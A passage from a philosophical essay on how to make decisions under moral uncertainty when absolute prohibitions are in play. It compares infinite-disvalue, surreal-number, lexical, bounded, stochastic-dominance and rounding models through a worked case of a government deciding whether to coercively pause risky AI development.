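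Suppose a leader is 99.9999% sure of the welfare view and has a one-in-a-million credence in the no-coercion view. The pause scores −∞ and continuing scores about −400 million, so she must let development continue. If her one-in-a-million credence were instead in the no-imposed-risk view, with a threshold of 2%, she would have to impose the pause. If she had a tiny credence in each, both options would score −∞ and tie again. Under this model, either a view she barely believes determines her choice or she gets no guidance.

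The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the conclusion, however odd it seems, or blaming the person for having any real credence in a fanatical theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. A credence of zero means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, yet they can imagine evidence for absolutism, such as all their intellectual peers coming to accept it after long reflection. They also think it overconfident to dismiss a view that Kant and Anscombe apparently held. In any case, lowering tiny credences to zero would not help someone whose credences are 0.40 and 0.35.

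MacAskill and colleagues mainly answer that ordinary decision theory faces the same problem. There is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only churchgoers, and decision theory has no wholly satisfactory way of handling that. They expect the best solution there to be the best solution for moral uncertainty too. This may show that the flaw is not particular to their rule, but it doesn't tell the leader what to do. The standard remedy is to set upper and lower limits on choiceworthiness. They think this has severe problems, one being that the importance of a decision then depends strangely on past events.

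Abandoning expected value would not be enough to escape this problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it will always give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. They argue that reckless theories prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff, whether or not they use expected utility.

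MacAskill and colleagues also offer two replies that apply only to moral uncertainty. The first is that absolutism may only rank options, so that how much worse one is than another has no meaning. In that case, they would combine it with other views by a voting method. The second keeps the infinite disvalue, but its effect depends on what the two theories value equally. If utilitarianism and absolutism give a life the same value, a lie is infinitely worse for the absolutist than for the utilitarian. If they instead treat a lie as equally bad, saving a life is infinitely more important for the utilitarian than for the absolutist, and Doug should lie. He need not be sure that this second comparison is right. On MacAskill and colleagues' figures, it is enough if his credence in the version of utilitarianism that treats a lie as equally bad is one 99th of his credence in absolutism.

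A similar match would let the welfare view affect the result in the worked case. If coercing one person were as bad on the welfare view as on the no-coercion view, the 320 million deaths that the pause prevents would also be infinitely important. MacAskill and colleagues admit, though, that matching the theories on the value of a life seems more natural.

### When views refuse to compare

Someone might think that survival and freedom are too different to compare. MacAskill and colleagues call the trouble such views cause "infectious incomparability", and they distinguish mild cases from radical ones. In a mild case, a person choosing a career may be unable to rank being an excellent philosopher against being an excellent clarinettist, but can still prefer being an outstanding clarinettist to a mediocre philosopher. On a radical view, the two values can never be traded off in this way.

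To include these views in the calculation, one can fill in the missing comparisons in every consistent way and call an option better only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on all of them. This works tolerably for mild cases but is disastrous for a radical view. Suppose a woman is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. One way of completing the second view assigns a value of a trillion to curing the headache and 1 to saving the lives. On that completion, curing the headache has higher expected choiceworthiness, so the method cannot rank saving the lives as better.

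MacAskill and colleagues reply that if a theory allows no comparisons within itself, there is no reason to assume it can be compared with other theories. They would rescale each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread across the options. The trillion then shrinks to an ordinary size, and the woman should save the hundred lives.

A leader with a small credence that risk and coercion are radically incomparable could use this method and still reach a decision. The method does not work for the infinite-disvalue model itself, because scores that include −∞ have no finite variance and so cannot be scaled down to match the variance of the welfare view's scores.

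### Infinities of different sizes

Most of the trouble comes from having only one size of infinity. The simplest repair is a principle that Bartha takes from George Schlesinger's discussion of Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. Schlesinger proposed that when two acts offer different chances of the same prize, we should prefer the better chance, even if the prize is infinite. Applied to harms, this means Smith's doctor should use the safest medicine. But the principle looks ad hoc without a wider theory behind it. It also can't rank options that involve different violations, as in the worked case, unless we already know how those violations compare.

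Bartha builds the wider theory by replacing values for single outcomes with ratios, which he calls relative utilities. A relative utility compares how far two outcomes lie from a third, the reference point. If the reference point is an outcome with no violation, coercing a researcher is infinitely further from it than causing a headache. But a 5% chance of coercing her is only five times as far from it as a 1% chance, a finite ratio that can be used to rank options.

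In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy objects that this framework does not allow infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. He argues that if infinite values are acceptable, infinitesimal credences should be too. Combining the two requires a richer number system. Wenmackers shows that this can be done with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitesimal ones. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* uses hyperreals too, to represent infinite utilities.

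Chen and Rubio use a still larger system, John Conway's surreal numbers. Unlike ∞, its basic infinite number, ω, obeys the familiar rules of arithmetic: ω + 1 is larger than ω, half of ω is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is 0. The three coin tosses that had no value now have the values 0.8ω, 0 and −0.8ω, in the intuitive order. Chen and Rubio also prove a version of the theorem that justifies maximising expected value. It preserves continuity by allowing surreal probabilities. For instance, a 1/ω chance of a violation worth −ω is exactly as bad as a sure loss of 1.

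Some objections to these repairs concern religion more than ethics. The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that if salvation is worth ω, something better is conceivable, namely ω + 1, whereas Pascal thought nothing could surpass salvation. An opponent of coercion has no reason to mind if one infinite value exceeds another. She probably believes that coercing two people is worse than coercing one, and only a system with different sizes of infinity can express that.

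With −ω in place of −∞, and still counting a risk violation only if people die, the worked case becomes:

Continuing: −0.020ω − 100 million

Coercive pause: −0.354ω − 20 million

The sums now differ, and Continuing wins. Reducing the extinction risk improves an option's score, as it should. The welfare view still has almost no influence, because 80 million is negligible compared with 0.334ω. It could only break an exact tie, much as it would if the decision-maker ranked options on the prohibitions first.

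### What counts as a violation

The pause's total of 0.354 has two parts. The pause is certain to coerce people, which adds the full 0.35 credence in the no-coercion view, and it leaves a 1% chance of extinction, which adds 0.40 × 0.01, or 0.004. Because ω multiplies both options' totals, we can drop it and compare the weighted violations directly. The comparison assumes that each option involves at most one violation of each prohibition and that violating either prohibition is equally bad.

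The result also depends on what the no-imposed-risk view counts as a violation:

| A risk violation occurs when | Continuing | Coercive pause | Option with less weighted violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People actually die | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 | 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.354 | Continuing |
| Anyone is exposed to any risk | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 | Continuing |
| Anyone is exposed to a risk above 2% | 0.40 | 0.35 | Coercive pause |

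Every row uses the same facts and credences. If only deaths count, continuing looks almost eighteen times better than the pause, but a 2% threshold is enough to make the pause the better choice.

Counting only deaths produces the most lopsided result because it discounts extinction by its probability, while the coercion is certain. The risk under Continuing would have to exceed 88.5% for 0.40 times that risk to exceed 0.354. A leader who used this definition would refuse to coerce 100,000 people even if doing so would reduce the chance of extinction from 80% to 1%. The definition also fits the no-imposed-risk view badly because, on that view, a gamble like Jill's is wrong even if her patient recovers.

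Counting any exposure to risk as a violation respects that idea, but it would forbid even making toast. It also makes safety improvements worthless again, because continuing scores 0.40 whether the risk is 5% or one in a million.

A threshold avoids both results, but pausing ranks above Continuing only if the threshold is between 1% and 5%, the range in which the no-imposed-risk view forbids only Continuing. Surreal numbers don't help choose the threshold.

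### Whether the violations are equally bad

In the calculation that counts only deaths, let an extinction be *k* times as bad as the coercion in the pause. Continuing then scores 0.020*k* and the pause scores 0.004*k* + 0.35, so the pause is better when *k* is greater than 0.35/0.016, or about 22. Many people would think it obvious that killing everyone is more than 22 times as bad as forcing 100,000 people to stop work. With a threshold of 2%, the pause is better unless a risk violation is less than 0.875 times as bad as the coercion. If any exposure counts, the pause is worse however bad a risk violation is, because both options involve the same risk violation and the pause adds coercion.

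Two violations need not be treated as equal just because both are infinitely bad. They would have to be if there were only one infinity, but then pausing and continuing would tie. Anyone who uses surreal numbers to fix this has accepted that one infinite wrong can be 22 times as bad as another.

Treating them as equal also hides a decision about how to count. Each option counted as at most one violation of each prohibition, however many people it affected. The philosopher Lee-Stronach distinguishes duties that we owe to particular people from duties that we owe to people in general, whoever they turn out to be. If the duty not to impose risk is of the general kind, exposing humanity might break it once. But consent belongs to individuals, so it is more natural for a consent-based prohibition to count one violation for each person wronged. If each unconsented death, each exposure and each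 act of coercion counts the same, the totals are:

| A risk violation occurs when | Continuing | Coercive pause |
|---|---|---|
| People actually die | 160,000,000 | 32,035,000 |
| Anyone is exposed to any risk | 3,200,000,000 | 3,200,035,000 |
| Anyone is exposed to a risk above 2% | 3,200,000,000 | 35,000 |

If only deaths count as violations, the pause now wins easily, although it lost badly before. If any exposure counts, continuing still wins, but by only 35,000 violations out of more than 3 billion, and the slightest extra weight on anything else the pause achieves for the people exposed could reverse that result. Some absolutists would reject both ways of counting, since rules like Nozick's side constraints do not require anyone to minimise violations.

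To explain what could make comparisons between moral views true, MacAskill and colleagues compare choiceworthiness to mass. A stone has a certain mass in itself, which we can compare with the mass it might have had if the world had been different. Likewise, they suggest, an option has a certain amount of choiceworthiness in the world where one moral view is true and another amount in the world where a different view is true, and both amounts lie on the same scale. On this account, if two theories rank all options the same way but one treats every wrong as twice as serious, they are different theories.

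This means the assumption of equality can be true or false, but does not show that it is true. Infinitely many no-coercion views forbid the same acts and differ only in how serious a violation is. The leader has to decide how to divide her 0.35 credence among them. MacAskill and colleagues would have her decide this as she would any other ethical question, by consulting her intuitions about cases and her reasons for finding a no-coercion view plausible.

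Those reasons could support treating the two wrongs as equal. Someone might accept both prohibitions because she thinks nobody may use another person's life without that person's agreement. She would then see imposing risk and coercing people as two forms of the same wrong, and have some reason to treat them as equally serious. Someone else might accept the ban on imposing risk because death ends everything that consent is meant to protect, and the ban on coercion because freedom is precious. She has no reason to expect the two wrongs to be equal, and some reason to think that imposing a risk of death is worse.

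A leader who finds no basis for comparing the views could fall back on equal variance, applied to the coefficients of ω. When only deaths count, the options differ by 0.04 on the no-imposed-risk view and by 1 on the no-coercion view. Giving the views the same spread means multiplying the first view's scores by 25, just above the break-even point of about 22, so the pause wins. This gives the two views equal influence, but it treats an extinction as 25 times as bad as the coercion. Treating the two violations as equally bad would instead favor continuing.

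She might also be unsure of the right value of *k* and spread her credence over several. Suppose she divides her 0.40 credence in the no-imposed-risk view between two versions, giving 99% of it to one on which *k* is 1 and 1% to one on which *k* is 10,000. The average *k* is about 101, so she must impose the pause, even though 99% of that credence is in a version on which she should not. If she gives any credence, however little, to a version on which an extinction is ω times as bad as the coercion, that version alone determines the choice. Surreal numbers stop a prohibition from tying with everything else, but a larger infinity can still dominate a smaller one, just as the smaller one dominates the welfare view.

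## Putting the prohibitions first in a lexical ranking

Infinite disvalue causes trouble because it puts every moral consideration on one scale. A lexical model uses several scales in a fixed order. It compares options on the prohibition first and uses other values only to break ties, much as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of words only when the first letters match. John Rawls coined the term "lexical priority" for this kind of ordering, though he considered it only a useful approximation for his theory of justice.

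### How lexical vectors work

A lexical vector is a list of numbers, one for each level, with the most important level first. Smith writes a death as ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache as ⟨0, −1⟩. A million headaches are ⟨0, −1,000,000⟩, which is still better than one death because the first level decides the comparison and 0 is higher than −1. Two deaths are ⟨−2, 0⟩, which is worse than one.

Under risk, we average each level separately. If P(o | A) is the probability that option A leads to outcome o, and uᵢ(o) is the value of that outcome on level i, then A's expected value on level i is

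EUᵢ(A) = Σₒ P(o | A) × uᵢ(o).

Of two options, the better has the higher expected value on the first level where they differ. This rule gives a sensible result for the doctor whose three medicines might each kill the patient. The medicines score ⟨−0.2, 0⟩, ⟨−0.01, 0⟩ and ⟨−0.00000001, 0⟩, and leaving him untreated scores ⟨−1, 0⟩, so she must use the safest medicine even though it might kill him.

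Lexical vectors also stay closer to standard decision theory than a single infinity does, because we have to give up only the continuity axiom. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the other axioms ranks options as if by lexical vectors.

### Which prohibition comes first

Suppose the decision-maker in the worked case is certain of one theory that ranks both prohibitions above welfare. Suppose also that a risk violation occurs only if people actually die. The theory can put either prohibition first or both on the same level.

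| Arrangement | Continuing | Coercive pause | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed risk first, coercion second | ⟨−0.05, 0⟩ | ⟨−0.01, −1⟩ | Coercive pause |
| Coercion first, imposed risk second | ⟨0, −0.05⟩ | ⟨−1, −0.01⟩ | Continuing |
| One level, counting expected violations | −0.05 | −1.01 | Continuing |
| One level, counting expected people wronged | −400 million | −80.1 million | Coercive pause |

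The facts are the same in every row. Welfare ranks below these levels, so it could only break a tie, and no row contains one. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the prohibitions or the unit of counting.

If the ban on imposed risk ranks first, the ranking favors pausing even if that coerces a billion people and cuts the risk only from 5% to 4.999999%. If the ban on coercion ranks first, it favors continuing even if that carries a 99% risk of extinction and pausing would coerce only one person. The lower-ranked ban still outweighs any amount of welfare, but even the slightest improvement on the higher-ranked ban outweighs it. Someone who accepted both bans as absolute could fairly object that the lower-ranked one no longer is.

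Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, gives a general reason for ranking one value above another: the lower value can depend on respect for the higher one. If we torture a child to make everyone else happy, the happiness has little or no moral value because of how we got it. The same reasoning does not show that the ban on imposed risk must come first. Only living people can enjoy freedom, but it does not follow that their freedom stops mattering whenever somebody's life is in slight danger. If it did, a government could confine everyone with a cough, since one of them might infect somebody fatally.

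The best reason for ranking the ban on coercion first is that the government would do the coercing itself, whereas the developers would create the extinction risk. But this is a reason to think that the government does not violate the ban on imposed risk, in which case there is no need to rank the two bans. Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic advantages, but giving them priority over survival is a much stronger claim.

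### Counting violations or counting people

A theory that puts both prohibitions on one level must specify what to count. If it counts violations, continuing has a 5% chance of causing one, the extinction, so the expected number is 0.05. The pause is certain to involve one violation and has a 1% chance of another, so the expected number is 1.01. If we instead count the people wronged, the expected number is 400 million for continuing. For the pause, it is 80 million from the remaining extinction risk, plus the 100,000 people the pause coerces.

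Counting the people wronged suits a consent-based prohibition better than counting violations, and the result does not depend on how we describe the government's acts. One could defend counting violations because a prohibition concerns what an agent does, and the government makes a single decision. But if officials sent a separate order to each of the 100,000 people, they would seem to commit 100,000 violations rather than one, though they would treat everybody exactly as before. When we count the people wronged, Continuing would rank above Pausing only if coercing a person were more than 3,200 times as bad as killing one.

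Some philosophers reject both counts because they think we should not add up different people's claims. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, points out that they can still rank options by whether each individual gets an appropriate chance of having her claim satisfied. In the worked case, that would mean comparing one person's risk of death, which the pause cuts by four percentage points, with one researcher's freedom to do her work. Many researchers might change jobs to avoid a 4% chance of dying, but on the no-coercion view they would have to make that choice themselves.

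Someone who accepts both prohibitions as side constraints, as Nozick would, cannot use a shared level at all, whichever unit she prefers.

### Why two theories have no common first level

A single theory can at least specify how its own violations compare, but a decision-maker torn between two theories has no such guidance. The no-imposed-risk view puts imposed risk on its first level, and the no-coercion view puts coercion there. Because each ranking applies only within its own theory, we can't use them to compare imposed risk with coercion.

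We could force a comparison by averaging the first numbers in the two vectors, weighted by credence. This gives the same totals as the surreal numbers, 0.020 for Continuing and 0.354 for the pause, so Continuing wins. But the units are arbitrary. Multiplying all the first-level numbers in the no-imposed-risk view by 100 doesn't change that view's ranking of the options, yet it makes the pause win.

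The welfare view is also hard to fit in, because it has only one level. If we match that level to the first level of the other views, hundreds of millions of expected deaths outweigh both prohibitions. If we match it to their second level, it matters only when the options tie on the first.

### The objection from risk

Lee-Stronach imagines an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. A higher limit would please passengers but might kill a few more pedestrians, and the official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction can justify a death. On the lexical model, she must refuse to raise the limit, no matter how small the extra risk or how many passengers would benefit. By the same reasoning, she should keep lowering the current limit until the cars stop.

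Two real options almost never have exactly the same chance of violating a prohibition, so a ranking that puts prohibitions first almost never reaches its lower levels. Huemer, like Jackson and Michael Smith before him, argues that any theory in which one consideration always comes first has this problem. He gives the example of a donor who believes that an artistic masterpiece is worth more than any quantity of lesser goods. Training and supporting almost anybody has some chance, however slight, of producing a masterpiece, so on her view she should give all her money to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

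Forbidding only intended harm may not eliminate uncertainty, although people usually know what they intend. According to Huemer's account, Jackson and Michael Smith objected that nobody can be completely certain of their own intentions, because some may be unconscious. Huemer adds that a person can intend to harm someone without knowing whether the victim is innocent, so we must still ask how probable innocence has to be for the prohibition to apply. This restriction would also abandon the no-imposed-risk view. Developers do not intend to kill anybody, but a government that enforces a pause does intend to coerce them, so only the ban on coercion would remain.

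Huemer's own solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight *W*, one with probability *p* has weight *pW*, and enough good can outweigh either. This lets the official set a speed limit, but it gives up absolute prohibitions, which others have tried to keep.

### What Lee-Stronach proved

Lee-Stronach sets out conditions that an acceptable absolutist rule should meet:

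- It classifies every morally relevant option as permissible or impermissible.
- It permits some acts that might violate a prohibition.
- It forbids some acts that are not certain to violate one.
- It treats morally equivalent acts alike, including a series of acts and the same series described as one act.
- If two options are equally good but one is less wrongful, and there is no other choice, it permits only the less wrongful one.

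The last condition is called moral dominance.

His impossibility results concern theories on which an act's permissibility depends only on the act itself, not on the alternatives. Such a theory must have a cut-off between the risks it permits and the risks it forbids. But enough permitted risks can together amount to a forbidden one. If moral properties simply add up, the theory then permits each act individually but forbids the series.

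Moral dominance creates a second contradiction. If two acts are equally good and both above the cut-off, but one is less wrongful, the theory forbids both, while moral dominance requires it to permit the less wrongful one. Lee-Stronach's thesis gives the example of someone who must play Russian roulette on an unwilling victim with either five or six bullets in the gun. The player should choose five, because that leaves the victim some chance of survival. Lee-Stronach calls this choice permissible only in a very thin sense, since the player still wrongs the victim and may deserve punishment.

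Even when a theory compares options, enough good will outweigh any violation if the theory maximises expected value on a single finite scale and each additional good adds its full value regardless of the others. Lee-Stronach proves that an absolutist can meet all the conditions by giving up either of these assumptions. A lexical ranking gives up the single scale, while a bounded scale gives up the second assumption by making additional goods worth less and less.

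This possibility result is a limited answer to Huemer, because a rule meets the condition about permissible risk if it permits a risky act in even one situation. The lexical rule permits one when every alternative is at least as risky, as in the case of the doctor with three medicines. It can still forbid the official to raise the speed limit, however large the benefit. Lee-Stronach accepts that, on this rule, the slightest chance of acting rightly takes priority over any certain good.

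Moral dominance would settle a choice between two equally effective pauses that coerced 100,000 and 50,000 people. It does not settle the worked case, because pausing is less wrongful than continuing under one prohibition and more wrongful under the other. Where neither option dominates, Lee-Stronach allows that a theory may still forbid both.

### Ignoring small risks

An absolutist can make the lexical model less demanding by ignoring very improbable outcomes. Smith credits Lee-Stronach with this approach and explains it with a drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. Suppose the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody, and we ignore anything less likely than one in five million. We delete the death and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. The drive now scores ⟨0, 0⟩, which is better than the ⟨0, −1⟩ for leaving the friend with a headache.

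The trouble is that the answer can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose a pile of 10 million pills contains ten poisoned ones, and the rest are painkillers. The chance of picking a poisoned pill at random is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is only one in ten million, so if we list the pills separately, we can ignore all ten. Picking any particular painkiller is just as improbable, and if we ignore those outcomes too, none remain.

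Lee-Stronach avoids this collapse by ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely one, so at least one outcome always counts. Smith shows, however, that dividing some outcomes more finely than others can still change the verdict. A government could exploit this by dividing a 5% risk of extinction into many scenarios, each too unlikely to count.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that ignoring a risk also means ignoring how bad the result would be. Suppose one car has a tiny chance of killing a person, and another has the same tiny chance of crashing and setting off the world's nuclear weapons. If we ignore chances that small, we have no reason to prefer the first car. This flaw is especially serious in a rule for decisions about extinction.

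In the worked case, both extinction risks and the certain coercion are far above any cut-off meant for trips to the pharmacy. The rule therefore gives a verdict even though every option might violate a prohibition, but the verdict is the same as before and depends on the order of the prohibitions. With a cut-off above 5%, the extinction risks would no longer count against either option. Continuing would then rank higher under either order, because only the coercion involved in pausing would still count.

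### Ignoring abnormal outcomes

Smith's own proposal, which the journal *Ergo* published in July 2025, keeps lexical vectors but ignores outcomes that are abnormal rather than improbable. As in his comparison of the toaster and the revolver, an outcome is abnormal if it would need special explanation. The most normal outcomes have an abnormality of 0, the next most normal have 1, and so on. The abnormality of "X or Y" is the lower of the two:

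ab(X or Y) = min{ab(X), ab(Y)}.

Probability does not work like this. Suppose someone spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of catching the disease. Her chance of catching it in any particular second is tiny, so if we could ignore any tiny probability, we could ignore the whole danger by dividing the hour into seconds. But an infection in any of those seconds would be normal. Likewise, if a person picked a pill at random from a pile and got a poisoned one, that would need no special explanation, so she may not ignore that possibility however large the pile is.

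Unlike the probability cut-off, the formula can never delete all of an option's possible outcomes. One of them must happen, so at least one has an abnormality of 0 given that option. Smith also proves that, beyond some point, finer descriptions no longer affect the ranking. After deleting the abnormal outcomes, we weigh the rest by probability in the usual way.

This model can also choose between options that all violate a prohibition. Coercion is a normal result of a coercive pause, so the decision-maker can't ignore it. If extinction would also be normal under both options, the choice depends on which prohibition ranks first. If extinction would be abnormal under both, the decision-maker may ignore it, and Continuing wins. Smith permits ignoring the risk but doesn't require it. He leaves open whether the option that wins when we ignore nothing is also permissible. If imposed risk ranks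 first, that option is the pause.

Smith is troubled that an outcome can be abnormal but quite probable. Extinction at 5% could be an example, if it would take a strange series of failures. He suggests that when the stakes are high, we could require an outcome to be more abnormal before ignoring it, but then someone has to decide how much more abnormal.

### Bounded values

Bounded theories return to a single scale but limit how much ordinary goods can add up to. Smith cites Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and Black (2020) as developing this strategy. Barrington illustrates it with a violation worth −10 million and a limit of 1,000 on the total value of all ordinary goods. A risk *p* of a violation then carries an expected loss of 10 million × *p*. If *p* is above one in 10,000, the expected loss exceeds 1,000 and no amount of ordinary good can justify the risk, though a smaller risk may be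 justifiable. The limit therefore produces a risk threshold without requiring us to ignore anything.

This approach always ranks the options, even if all of them are certain to violate a prohibition, because each gets a finite number. If each violation in the worked case counts as −10 million, Continuing scores −500,000 and the pause scores −10.1 million. Welfare limited to 1,000 can't close that gap, so Continuing ranks higher. If each person wronged counts as −10 million instead, the pause ranks far higher. Bounding the value of welfare doesn't settle whether to count violations or people wronged.

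Barrington's main objection is that the approach goes wrong when duties have several ranks. Suppose saving lives ranks above saving money, the first life saved is worth 1 million, and the total value of saving lives cannot exceed 5 million. The head of a charity drives to work, where he will approve a plan that saves 5 million people. He can take a car that would save one more life, through its effect on the climate, or a car that would save him a dollar, worth 1. After the first life, the other 4,999,999 lives are worth less than 4 million in total, an average of under 0.8 each. The additional life is worth even less, so under the theory he should save the dollar.

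This matters for extinction because a theory that also limited how bad deaths can be in total could treat the deaths of all 8 billion people as almost no worse than the deaths of 7 billion.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a threshold from a principle that is very hard to reject, which is never to choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Each has a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so the second dominates even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads.

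Suppose a man has a ticket for a big game this afternoon but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise is worth +∞ and breaking one −∞. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. With a 50% chance that he promised, the probabilities of reaching each level are:

| | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
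| Going to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so he must help Petunia. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching 20, compared with 49% for painting, so painting no longer dominates and the principle allows him to go to the game. The infinities only mark the top and bottom of the scale. Nobody multiplies them by a probability, so a tiny chance of a broken promise does not outweigh everything else.

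A threshold of 50% seems far too lax for serious wrongs, because it would let a judge punish someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that the principle sets only a minimum standard, to which absolutists may add stricter rules. Uncertainty about other things can also lower the threshold. If the man's team has a one-in-three chance of losing and he would hate to watch it lose, he must help Petunia once the chance that he promised reaches 40%.

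The 50% result assumes that one option is certainly permissible, which is not true in the worked case, but we can still apply the principle. If all violations are equally bad and only actual deaths count as risk violations, the pause is certain to involve a violation, while Continuing has a 95% chance of involving none. Continuing therefore dominates. If we instead rank outcomes by the number of people wronged, neither option dominates, so the principle permits either. Continuing has a 95% chance of wronging nobody, while the pause is certain to wrong someone. But the pause has a 99% chance of wronging no more than 100,000 people, compared with 95% for Continuing. The principle also permits either option if all violations are equally bad and exposing people to a risk above some threshold below 1% is itself a violation, because both options are then certain to involve one.

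Another of Tarsney's arguments threatens every absolutist theory that permits some risks. Suppose a woman may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do the same. It seems that she may also do it a thousand times herself, or all at once, or by pressing one button that carries out her thousand choices. Small further steps lead to pressing the button as a single choice, then to pressing it when she knows that exactly ten innocent people will die, and finally to pressing it when she knows their names. She may then kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, so the prohibition was not absolute.

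Tarsney thinks the least bad place for an absolutist to draw the line is between making a thousand choices with one button and making a single choice. On this view, a government that permits all frontier releases with one law has made a single choice, so it cannot defend the total risk by pointing out that each release is fairly safe.

### Filtering and rounding

Barrington's own theory, filtered maximization, first removes any option whose expected "duty value" is too low, then selects the remaining option with the highest expected value overall. If a killing has a duty value of −10 million and the minimum is −1,000, the filter removes any single act with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing one person. Smaller risks still count in the final choice, so a driver choosing between two cars that pass the filter and are otherwise alike must take the safer one. When duties have several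 ranks, the filter runs once for each rank, and the higher duties count again in every later round.

Both options in the worked case fail this test by a very large margin. Barrington says it is still an open question what to do when the filter removes every option, so the theory gives no verdict here.

Barrington's figures are only illustrations, but changing them does not help much. With 8 billion potential victims, an extinction risk would have to be below about one in 80 trillion to pass the filter. To permit the pause, we would have to lower the minimum until it allowed 80 million expected deaths. The filter would then also allow a government to kill 80 million people for certain, since the expected number of deaths is the same. Hardly anyone would call a rule an absolute prohibition if it let the government do this when the benefits were large enough.

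Barrington allows duties of equal rank to offset each other. If saving lives ranks equally with not coercing people, and we measure the pause against Continuing, the pause might pass because it saves 320 million expected lives. A stricter version gives each duty its own filter, so the pause would have to pass the coercion filter separately.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023), a paper about training AI systems with absolute constraints, replaces the filter with rounding. It rounds each option's expected value on the first lexical level to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, then breaks ties by ordinary expected value. Small risks round to zero. Two large risks that are nearly equal usually round to the same number, so a large benefit can decide between them. Someone who only filters out small probabilities must always take the smaller of two large risks, even if the difference is minute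 and the other option would cure billions of headaches.

Rounding gives a verdict even when every option violates a prohibition, but the verdict depends on *n*, the unit we round to. If we count violations and round to the nearest whole number, Continuing scores 0 and the pause scores −1, so Continuing wins. If we round to the nearest ten, both score 0 and we choose by welfare. If we count people wronged, the pause wins when *n* is 10 million, but both options round to zero when *n* is 1 billion, so we again choose by welfare. Barrington leaves *n* to the context. With a large enough *n*, a government would be permitted to coerce 100,000 people whenever the expected benefits were greater than the harm, which the no-coercion view forbids.

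## Why a ranking of options cannot forbid all of them

Infinite values, lexical levels and rounding are different ways to score options, but all three permit the option with the best score, or all of the best if several tie. They therefore always permit at least one option, even when the decision-maker is certain of a theory that contains both prohibitions and so forbids both Continuing and the coercive pause. In that case, the infinite-disvalue model ties the two options and permits both, while the lexical model permits one.

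If both options are allowed, a leader can toss a coin to choose between them. If both are wrong, she should keep looking for another option until she has to act, and admit afterwards that she wronged somebody.

### The proof

A ranking is complete if, of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. If the only options are pausing and continuing, then either pausing is at least as good as continuing, or continuing is at least as good as pausing. A rule that permits the best option therefore cannot forbid both.

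For a longer list, the ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. Suppose we compare two options, keep the better one (or either if they tie), then compare it with the next option, and so on to the end of the list. By transitivity, the last option we keep is at least as good as all the others, so the rule permits it.

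In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) uses this result to show that some moral theories cannot be forms of consequentialism, which he defines as maximising a single complete ranking of possible worlds. His example is a theory that absolutely forbids violating rights but recognises so many that people sometimes cannot avoid violating one.

The proof assumes that the list of options is finite. Suikkanen describes a case in which God promises to create as many units of happiness as the number you name. Whatever number you name, you could have done better by naming a larger one. A government would be in the same position if it could pause for any number of days and each extra day made things better. But this problem has nothing to do with consent, and it doesn't show how both options could be forbidden when there are only two.

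Another way to forbid every option is to give up transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* reports Martin Peterson's suggestion that options could be ranked in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each option is then worse than another, so all three are forbidden. With only two options, the pause would have to be better than Continuing and Continuing better than the pause, which makes no sense if "better" has its usual meaning.

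### Restating a theory as a ranking

To consequentialize a theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the best one always gives the same verdicts as the theory. For example, if a theory forbids breaking promises, we can treat a broken promise as part of the outcome and rank outcomes that contain one below outcomes that do not. If the prohibition is absolute, this ranking holds no matter what else the outcomes contain.

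The general method for expressing prohibitions as a ranking is to place the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of all the forbidden alternatives. In a prohibition dilemma, every available act is forbidden. We can still rank these acts, but one will come first, and a rule that permits the top-ranked act will permit it.

Some philosophers want such a ranking for practical reasons. Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, restates his theory as a ranking so that he can use decision theory when an act's outcome is uncertain. He need not believe that the ranking explains why an act is wrong, but it must give the right verdicts. The infinite and lexical models have the same purpose, so a wrong verdict is a serious fault in them.

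James Dreier thinks that every plausible theory can be consequentialized, and he would reply that a theory that forbids every option is not plausible. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible and counts it in consequentialism's favour that it rules them out. They may be right, but showing that requires a moral argument. A leader who is unsure whether dilemmas exist should not settle the question by choosing a scoring method that cannot represent them.

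Suikkanen identifies five ways to consequentialize theories that contain dilemmas. He argues that each one either produces dilemmas in the wrong cases or needs an extra assumption whose only support is that it puts the dilemmas where we want them.

### Leaving gaps in the ranking

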